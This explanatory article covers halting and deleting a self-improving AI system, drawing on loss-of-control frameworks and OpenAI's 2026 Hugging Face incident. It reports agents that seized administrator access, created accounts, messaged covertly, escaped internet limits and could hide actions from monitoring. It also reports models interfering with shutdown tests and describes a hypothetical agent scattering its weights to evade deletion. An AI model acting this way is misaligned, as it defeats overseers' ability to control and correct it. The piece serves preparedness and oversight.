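# Shutting Down a Self-Improving AI System and Destroying Its Code

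## What would be shut down and what would be destroyed

Shutting down a self-improving AI system and destroying its code is one proposed response to loss of control, in which the system acts outside the authority of its developer or operator and they cannot promptly regain control. A self-improving system changes its own weights or code, or builds its successors, with little or no human direction. The proposal combines a halt with destruction. A halt stops the system's operation or training but keeps its weights, code and records, so the developer can later reverse it. Destruction permanently deletes the weights, the training code and all known copies.

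### The layers of a system and the ladder of responses

A large AI model in use consists of many parts in many places. The developer normally runs many copies at once, each working on a different task. Every copy loads the same model weights, the numbers learned in training, which together with a small amount of software are enough to run the model. A model that works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, also has agent software, which consists of its tools, instructions and stored notes. During training, the software saves checkpoints at intervals, which are snapshots from which an engineer can resume. The developer also has the training code (the software, settings and methods that produce the weights), the training data, the chips and datacentres, and the staff's knowledge of which methods worked and which failed.

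Four responses reach different parts of this stack. In order of severity, they are throttling, suspension, a halt and destruction. Throttling limits a system's speed, the number of its copies, its tools or its network access. Suspension stops particular tasks or services for a time. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built a tool for this called Control Room, which centrally watches its models' tasks and can stop them. A halt stops everything but, unlike destruction, deletes nothing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes an example in which OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in 2026 and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

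| Layer | Throttling | Suspension | Halt | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Slower, or with fewer tools | Some stop | All stop | All stop |
| Agent software | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone if the deletion covers it |
| Weights and checkpoints | Remain | Remain | Remain | Known copies gone |
| Training code | Remains | Remains | Remains | Known copies gone |
| Training data | Remain | Remain | Remain | Gone if the deletion covers them |
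| Hardware | In use | Partly idle | Idle | Free for another model |
| Staff knowledge | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the machines. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for cases where the developer may not, and sorts the possible measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 affects only a single datacentre. Class 1 shuts down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and severs networks. Class 2 shuts down power and production, and he expects the loss of medical care, food and water to affect billions of people. A more drastic shutdown is not necessarily more permanent, and even a Class 2 measure need not delete anything. A power cut stops every copy in a region but leaves the weights on the disks. Gruetzemacher therefore needs a further step, "threat neutralization", which removes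 the danger before anyone lifts the containment, and destruction belongs to that step.

### Self-improvement, from 1965 to late 2026

The idea of a machine that improves itself goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Proposals to destroy a self-improving system deal with the case in which it is not.

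Plenty of software improves without doing anything close to what Good described. A recommendation system that updates daily on its users' clicks gets better at recommending but not at updating itself. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, reserves "recursive" self-improvement for a loop in which the product of one round makes the next round of improvement more effective. An early design for such a loop, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, could rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help, and such proofs are close to impossible in real engineering. Current systems don't require a proof. They propose a change, run it, test the result, keep what scores well and start again.

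Self-improving systems differ in where they store their gains, and a deletion would have to include that part of the system. In July 2026 the start-up Weco presented AIDE², in which one agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another and, by Weco's account, beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. Those gains are in the agent's code, so erasing the model's weights but keeping that code might preserve much of the improvement. A November 2026 preprint from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities dealt with changes to the weights instead. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how a freely downloadable model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session. Every session began again from the original weights,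 so the gains did not accumulate. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

The larger claims concern the developers' own research. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On OpenAI's internal self-improvement index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The index is hard to interpret because, as 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out, OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weighting or the formula, and the score measures how well a model takes part in research, not recursive gain. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public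 model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

The best outside check comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimate that the company now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from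 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

Hyperdimensional cites sceptics who object that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR considered that explanation and is confident that growth in training compute does not account for the acceleration. A change of method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

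Even if METR is right, a doubled pace is not the explosion Good described. If capability grows by a constant amount *k* each year, doubling *k* gives a steeper straight line. Self-sustaining acceleration requires *k* to keep rising because capability has risen, and to rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of each further improvement. Nobody has shown that this happens. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The absence of proof is only moderately reassuring, since METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

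People still set the goals, tests and budgets, while models do a growing share of the work. Someone who wanted to shut down "the self-improving system" at a leading laboratory in late 2026 would therefore be targeting a research operation made up of both people and models. Stopping the models would slow that operation, but the staff could keep working with the training code, at closer to the pace they had before the models helped.

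### The argument for destruction

The case for going beyond a halt rests on five premises.

1. The system is out of control.
2. Someone could restart, copy or steal whatever remains after a halt.
3. The code is scarce, so nobody else has an equivalent or could soon build one.
4. Deletion can reach every copy.
5. The harm that destruction averts exceeds the loss it causes.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false, and each can be false while the other four are true. For example, a runaway system with open weights is dangerous but not scarce, because anyone can download it. A closely guarded system may be scarce enough that every copy could be deleted, but it may never have left its developer's control.

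It is hard to judge whether a system is out of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. It also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, on which corrective measures stop working only at level 5. The Institute finds that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or deployed products, but still describes loss of control itself as hypothetical. An indicator may therefore justify an investigation or a suspension well before it supports the first premise, that the system is out of control. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. In the impossible cases the premise is true, but nobody can delete the system.

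Facebook researchers stopped some experiments with bargaining chatbots, but newspapers reported in 2017 that the company had shut down two bots because they had invented their own language. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the study, which trained software to bargain over books, hats and balls. In some runs the researchers rewarded the bots for good deals but not for good English, and the bots drifted into a repetitive shorthand. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the shorthand conveyed meaning efficiently but was of no use to researchers who wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Mike Lewis told Snopes that there was no panic and that the project continued, with the team stopping those particular experiments and using other techniques to keep the bots to English. In one technique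 described in the paper, the researchers held one of the two bargaining models fixed, because updating both had led them away from human language. The team published the code and data instead of destroying the code. On the ladder above, this was a suspended experiment followed by a change of settings.

The second premise has better support. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment without neutralizing the threat returns everyone to the conditions they started from. He mainly has in mind an adversarial system, one that works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another faster than anyone can supervise, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt a falling stock market, which operators can reset once they have found the fault. Disabling the mechanism through which the systems coordinated may be enough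 to fix the problem, and deleting their weights would add little. He also names an alternative to eradicating an adversarial system, which is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, though he doubts that many governments would accept the burden.

The evidence is mixed on whether the methods are scarce. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a description of the methods would help a competitor that much, the methods are not yet widely known, but deleting one company's files would not eliminate them either. The Illinois experiment is clearer evidence against scarcity, since it ran in a few hours on a downloadable model and a single graphics chip, though its gains were small.

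A system may prevent its own complete deletion by hiding a copy of itself. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical rogue agent that splits its weights across thousands of consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their containment, the program reassembles the agent. He concedes that the agent would need many login credentials and would run very slowly. But a developer that had erased every copy in its inventory would have no direct way of knowing that the hidden one existed.

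The last premise should compare destroying the system with keeping it halted, rather than with letting it run. A halt already prevents most of the harm if it holds. The only further benefit of destruction is to reduce the remaining risk that the dangerous system runs again. This benefit must be weighed against the loss of whatever uses the deleted weights, code and records still had.

### Who might act

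The parties that could attempt any of this reach different layers of the system. The developer holds the weights, checkpoints and training code, and has the best idea of where the copies are, but it also has the most to lose by deleting them. A government can compel a developer within its jurisdiction and can act on several companies, or on power and network infrastructure, at once, but it depends on others to find out what exists. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic by invitation, METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models, and an official who has to decide urgently may well know less.

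An outsider, whether a rival company, a foreign state or a private group, has neither the inventory nor the authority. It might halt active copies by cutting a cable, disabling a datacentre or breaking into a server, but it could seldom tell whether it had deleted the last set of weights. Gruetzemacher notes that when a system is spread across borders, the choice is between international coordination and unilaterally violating other countries' sovereignty. The gap between halting the system and destroying it is therefore widest for an outsider, because the layers it can most easily hit are the ones its target can most easily replace.

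## Stopping a running system

When a developer still controls its machines, halting a model takes about seven steps. Someone has to detect the problem, and someone with authority has to decide to halt the model. Engineers then stop the running copies, revoke their credentials and network access, look for copies elsewhere, move any service that relied on the model to a fallback, and confirm that nothing is still running. The order can vary, and responders may cut the network before stopping the copies if they fear that one will escape.

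### Where the steps break

Detection depends mostly on the developer's own monitoring. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that independent evaluators validate little of this monitoring and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a trial in which Anthropic ran its automated monitor ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of them every time and never caught 20 of them. The attacks were purpose-built, so the trial doesn't measure how often the monitor misses everyday misbehaviour, but a monitor with such gaps should not be the only trigger for a halt.

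An alert is of little use if nobody knows whether it warrants stopping the system. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. Without a threshold, an on-call engineer has to weigh a definite loss, such as a ruined experiment, against a harm that may not exist. A default rule for uncertain cases can help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

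Governments face the same decision with less information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the most senior committee of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response.

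Stopping the copies is difficult because, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. Cluster management software also commonly restarts crashed jobs automatically. This is useful in a training run that lasts for weeks, but to halt a system, engineers must cancel the job's standing instructions as well as end the process. Gruetzemacher cites research in which some models interfered with shutdown in tests, so the control that stops a model should be somewhere the model cannot alter it.

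After responders stop the copies they have found, any copy they missed can still use the system's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let software log in). A developer can revoke the credentials it issued and remove accounts that agents created on its systems. It cannot revoke another company's credentials, so an agent that has obtained some keeps that access until the other company acts. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or for a whole company account, but such a switch can only block credentials that its owner manages.

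A search for copies can miss some even inside a single company. Researchers adapt a model for a side project, save a checkpoint and move on, and the file's name may not show which model it came from. Even an inventory that was complete when compiled may be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

Services that depend on the model can fall back on its predecessor, but the predecessor may have the same fault if the cause is something both models share, such as training data or a common ancestor. Another company's model, simpler software or human staff would avoid that problem, provided someone has arranged for them before the emergency.

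Developers can most reliably confirm that a system has stopped on their own machines, where job records and power use show whether chips are idle. No measurement can rule out a copy elsewhere. Confirmation also relies on the same monitoring that may have missed the problem as it grew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring.

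### One company's servers, spread copies and open weights

How well these steps work depends on where the copies are. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to datacentres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. Open weights create another difficulty, because people may have obtained their copies legally and not want to stop running them.

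| Step | Closed model on its developer's servers | Model that has spread to other machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's monitors and logs | Victims or cloud providers may notice first | Each operator watches its own copy, or doesn't |
| Decide | One company | Many companies, perhaps several governments | Each operator, unless a government intervenes |
| Stop the copies | End the jobs | Reach every machine, usually through its owner | Only where operators agree or authorities compel them |
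| Revoke access | The developer's own keys and networks | Every provider whose credentials the system holds | Each operator's own keys and networks |
| Find other copies | Search the inventory and storage | Trace network activity without a complete list | No complete list can exist |
| Move services | To another model | Depends on which infrastructure responders cut | Users may simply keep running the model |
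| Confirm | Good evidence | Partial evidence | Possible for one copy, impossible for the model |

Stopping one agent built on an open-weight model does not stop other people from using the model. If such an agent starts attacking other computers, the person running it can stop it as completely as OpenAI could stop one of its own agents, but another user can start a similar agent with the same model the next day.

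A closed model that escapes may remain vulnerable for a while. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a narrow period in which a system already operates independently but has not yet made backup copies or spread across multiple machines. During that period it still depends on computers and networks that responders can identify. MIRI researchers suggest tracing the system's internet address to the hardware it runs on, and using tools that recognise AI-written text to help locate it, but they warn that tracking it down could be effectively impossible. A few hours of indecision could therefore determine which column of the table applies.

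### OpenAI's halts from June to October 2026

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of trying to stop its own systems. Several of its models were undergoing a test of their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates up to the end of July come from the company's technical report.

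| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity in the research network, which responders traced to the evaluation | Nothing. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, signs that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online |
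| 7 July | | Restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of an intrusion | Nothing. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | Stopped the evaluation, blocked it from running again and cut outbound network access |
| 23 July | | Reported the research model's whole family shut down and the weights locked |
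| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | One more checkpoint from the same family, with little traffic | Shut it down |
| August | Early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run had reached the live internet | Stopped that run by hand |
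| 25 September | | Announced a pause for its most capable models |
| 1 October | Flaws that its own test agents had found | Resumed training after fixing them |

In June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents had exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission in late May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of those messages. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the missed warnings to gaps in the company's governance as well as its monitoring.

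The repair in early July is a small example of lifting containment before removing the threat, which Gruetzemacher warns about. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. The company had rebuilt the server and revoked credentials, but it had not halted the models. The main model had trained during the weeks when the improper access was open, and repairing the server could not undo anything it had learned from that access.

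OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies had been investigating the same intrusion, each from its own side. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI also paused research-cluster runs that used its frontier models and could execute code.

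OpenAI did not shut down the last known checkpoint until 29 July, ten days after the alert, even though conditions were very favorable. The company controlled the research environment, the research model was never meant for release, and staff could search their own storage. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products, so the company never had to test a fallback for customers.

The July response was a halt as defined here, although OpenAI removed some files. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. These steps left fewer places from which anyone could run the model, but OpenAI kept the model. It decides task by task whether affected models can return to use, with limited network access, monitoring and review.

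The August pause was narrower, applying only to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent the two weeks strengthening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses and expanding its monitoring. Smaller training runs then resumed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the largest planned run had to wait for more evidence that the safeguards worked and the models were aligned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run started on 28 August.

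By then OpenAI had drawn up new procedures. Automated monitors read the models' actions and written reasoning, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The company was also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. It calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for, and events in June had already shown that an alert does not always lead to a halt.

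The September incident tested the new arrangements within a month. Monitoring caught the agent, but the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that someone stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, the responders exceeded the limit by about two hours.

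OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab News. Training would resume once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further attacks on its own defences. The company added that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It also decided not to resume training the model from the September run, and around the same time it shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

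OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which counts from the incident on 20 September. The restart and the public announcement of the wider pause were only six days apart. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments in which it now trains and evaluates these models.

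OpenAI both set the conditions for this restart and judged whether it had met them. METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's systems after an earlier pilot review, and the company told them it had patched all those affecting its product safeguards. The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the patches. Their review did not directly check the October training environment, and outsiders still have to rely largely on the company's word.

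### What the response frameworks recommend

Most of the failures in OpenAI's record concern escalation, a major focus for Somani and colleagues. They want developers to define escalation protocols in advance, rehearse them regularly, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to work out with developers what counts as loss of control, and to consider requiring companies to report incidents, setting up safe channels for employees to raise concerns, and tracking large computing resources. These proposals fit what happened in June, when the people who had the alert saw no reason to stop. The September run shows that a written protocol also needs practice and working equipment.

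Gruetzemacher proposes automating some of these decisions with circuit-breakers for accidents, which could operate inside a company, across a country or across borders. He wants them to fail safe, so that the system disconnects by default if something compromises the cut-off mechanism. Machines that come back afterwards should run in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have checked them. Against a system that deliberately resists control, he prefers escalating measures that people authorise at progressively higher levels and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

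It is unclear which of the two responses an incident like July's calls for. The agents repeatedly got around OpenAI's controls, which looks adversarial, but OpenAI concluded that they were trying to score well on a test. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. Responders with only the first few alerts will not know a system's motive, so a sensible procedure would start with measures that are easy to reverse and suit either case, such as stopping the run and cutting its network access.

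Automation is much harder to defend for Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures, shutting down power and production. He generally rules out circuit-breakers there because a false alarm would be catastrophic, and he calls for extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. Yet he doubts that anyone could become that confident quickly. He suggests that some protocols might have to default to a shutdown if officials cannot contact the people who control the infrastructure, which would make a communications failure more dangerous than it already is. In his framework, he largely leaves the problem of verification to others.

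Barnett and colleagues approach the problem through hardware. They focus mainly on a coordinated, worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, which would require authorities to be able to restrict training, the running of finished models, and later modifications to them. They list the measures needed and rate how ready the technology is. A "high" rating means no technical hurdle remains, while "low" means that not even a working prototype exists or that important aspects remain undefined.

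| Measure | Readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Inspecting datacentres periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at datacentres | High |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Concentrating AI computing in registered datacentres | Medium |
| Reporting chips' locations through secure hardware | Low |
| Enforcing limits through features built into chips | Low |
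| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

These preliminary judgements from 2025 rate technology, not political will. Governments could in principle start inspecting datacentres now, but they would first have to agree to do it. The ratings reflect the same divide between a confined system and one that has spread, since the measures that reach large datacentres are mostly ready while those that would reach home computers are not. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence, which authorities could withhold to cut off a system's computing power. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

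MIRI also proposes ways to make it harder for a rogue system to spread during an emergency. Cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms could require customers to prove they are human, which would limit the system's ability to rent computers, move money or hire people. These checks would be most useful if companies introduced them before an emergency. They would do little against a system that uses accounts stolen from real customers.

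Gruetzemacher discusses the fallback step most fully, under the heading of resilience. He gives priority to food, medicine and backup power, so that people can survive the loss of networks or electricity during a shutdown. He argues that these preparations also make a shutdown more likely when it is needed, since officials will hesitate less if they know the damage will be manageable. A credible shutdown might even deter a system that was considering resistance. The argument about officials is more convincing because it relies on ordinary human caution, while the argument about deterrence assumes a good deal about how such a system would reason.

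### Last-resort options

If a system had already spread around the world, the ordinary steps might not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for RAND, examines three extreme measures that someone could in principle carry out quickly and alone: releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue system, shutting down the global internet, and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics. Vermeer's findings give little support to people who, as he told Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI*, "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that none of the three is reliable and that each involves great uncertainty, catastrophic collateral damage and prohibitive practical barriers.

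Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI. A "hunter/killer" would seek out the rogue system and erase it from the machines it occupied. "Digital vermin" would multiply rapidly and compete with it for computing resources, which might weaken it or reveal its location, though Vermeer is unsure whether they could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher objects that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the system it hunted. The rogue system might also turn the new AI to its own advantage, a risk that 112.ua mentions in its summary of Vermeer's argument. Gruetzemacher would reserve both tools for after containment, because neither immediately cuts off the computers, networks and power the rogue system needs.

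A global internet shutdown would stop the system from moving between networks, if anyone could achieve it. The internet consists of separately run networks that use a shared routing protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Interfering with those exchanges could isolate large regions. But the internet has many cables and alternative routes so that traffic can get around a failure, and these could make a complete disconnection practically impossible. Gruetzemacher says a partial disruption could still hinder the system, although he expects the system would probably continue to spread.

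Cutting the network also does not stop a copy already running on local machines. The people trying to find that copy would lose the network they use to coordinate, and hospitals, banks and suppliers would lose it too.

The nuclear option relies on a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. When a nuclear weapon explodes above most of the atmosphere, its radiation knocks electrons out of air molecules. These electrons move through the Earth's magnetic field and produce a burst of radio energy, which drives damaging currents through power lines and electronic equipment across a very wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific, Starfish Prime, put out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,300 kilometres away. Modern electronics differ greatly from those of 1962, so it is hard to predict which machines would fail.

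A government would have to detonate nuclear weapons over many countries to reach a system spread across the world, and another nuclear power could mistake the first explosion for an attack. The electromagnetic pulse would disable power grids and communications along with the datacentres, while shielded facilities might keep working. It could also leave weights intact, as an ordinary power cut could, for example on a disconnected drive in a protected building.

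## Deleting model weights and code

Stopping a system leaves its weights on disk, so they have to be deleted separately. The files are easy to copy and carry away. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive small enough for a coat pocket. The downloadable model in the Illinois experiment has 27 billion weights and needs about 54 gigabytes. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts these sizes to a quarter, usually with a modest loss of quality.

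### Copies and descendants

Deleting a file does not normally erase its data. The computer removes the entry that records where the file is, and the data stay in place until something else overwrites them. Solid-state drives spread writes across the drive to even out wear, so a deliberate overwrite can miss the old data. Cloud storage may also keep copies in other buildings, earlier versions of files, and backups that expire only after weeks or months.

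Engineers can avoid much of the work of finding and deleting every copy by using cryptographic erasure. They store the weights only in encrypted form and destroy the key when they want the model gone. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in forgotten backups. In practice, chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so a machine holds a readable copy while it runs the model. Destroying the key does not affect a readable copy that someone has saved.

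Cloud companies that sell access to the model, contractors, outside evaluators and government agencies with their own isolated networks may also hold copies of the weights. The developer can tell them to delete their copies but usually can't verify that they did. Checkpoints add many more files to delete, since a snapshot from the day before a training run ended is nearly the same model as the final version. Even on its own systems, OpenAI needed ten days in July 2026 to shut down the last known checkpoint.

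Models derived from the original are harder to trace than copies of it. A fine-tuned model is the original with a little more training, so it keeps most of the original's abilities. A distilled model is a second, usually smaller model trained on the outputs of the first. It need not share any of the original's weights, so a search for matching files would miss it, but it may still behave in the way that caused the alarm. How much of the original's ability carries over varies. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) reports that a flower classifier reached 52% accuracy when trained on synthetic images, compared with 96% when trained on the originals they imitated. Developers of language models have since made much better use of synthetic text, so the low accuracy offers little reassurance.

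It may be impossible to say exactly what counts as part of a self-improving system. The system may have written training data, tests and software for its successors, as well as a lot of unrelated code. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so an order to delete everything Claude had contributed to would destroy much of the company's recent work. Whoever decides what to delete has to weigh the harmless work that a broad order would destroy against the useful pieces of the system that a narrow one would leave behind.

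Nobody can prove that the deletion is complete. A search that finds no copies rules out only the places that were searched. Records of outgoing traffic are better evidence. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours at full speed, and a developer that meters its traffic would probably notice. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes about 18 days and is much easier to miss. The records are also weak evidence if the system could tamper with them, which is a realistic worry given the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring.

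An inventory can miss copies even when no one is hiding them, as happened with smallpox. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories officially held the virus. In 2014 staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

### Removing part of a model

A developer might prefer to remove only the dangerous part of a model rather than delete all of it. Achille and colleagues, who worked at Amazon's cloud division, survey ways to do this when the problem is in the training data. They use the term "model disgorgement" for removing both the data and its effects on the model. The surest method is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, but they consider this unworkable for a very large model after every request. Stefano Soatto, a co-author, told Semafor that the existing solution was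 to throw everything away and start again, which was "quite costly" (*‘Disgorgement’: Amazon researchers suggest ways to get rid of bad AI data*).

Unlearning, which takes less computation than retraining, estimates what a small batch of examples contributed to the model and cancels it out. It can offer only a probability that the influence is gone, and Achille and colleagues report that the usual estimates fail on large networks. Developers can do better if they split the data into compartments before training and train a separate sub-model on each. They can then drop or retrain only the sub-models that used the bad data. In image-recognition tests, removing data this way took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, but the combined sub-models made more errors than a single model trained on all the data.

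Another advance precaution, differential privacy, adds noise during training so that no single example matters much. Its guarantee has an exact form. Suppose an observer tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data, and accepts a false-alarm rate of α. The observer's chance of correctly detecting the example is then at most

*e*^ε · α + δ

where the developer chooses ε and δ. With α at 5%, ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, the limit is about 5.5%, hardly better than guessing. For a group of *k* related examples, however, ε grows to roughly *k*ε. With 30 examples it reaches 3, the limit rises to 100%, and the guarantee is empty.

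That weakness is decisive for a self-improving system. Its ability to write code or plan an experiment comes from a very large share of its training data, not from 30 examples or one compartment. Achille and colleagues also point out that a model may still produce something close to the deleted material by working it out from what is left. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that, for models that generate text or images, "removal" does not mean what people intuitively take it to mean. Most of the more rigorous methods come from older kinds of machine learning and need special preparation during training, so a developer cannot apply them to a finished model that lacked it. Unlearning may still be useful against a narrow hazard, but someone who doesn't trust the system as a whole has to delete all the weights.

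### Disgorgement orders

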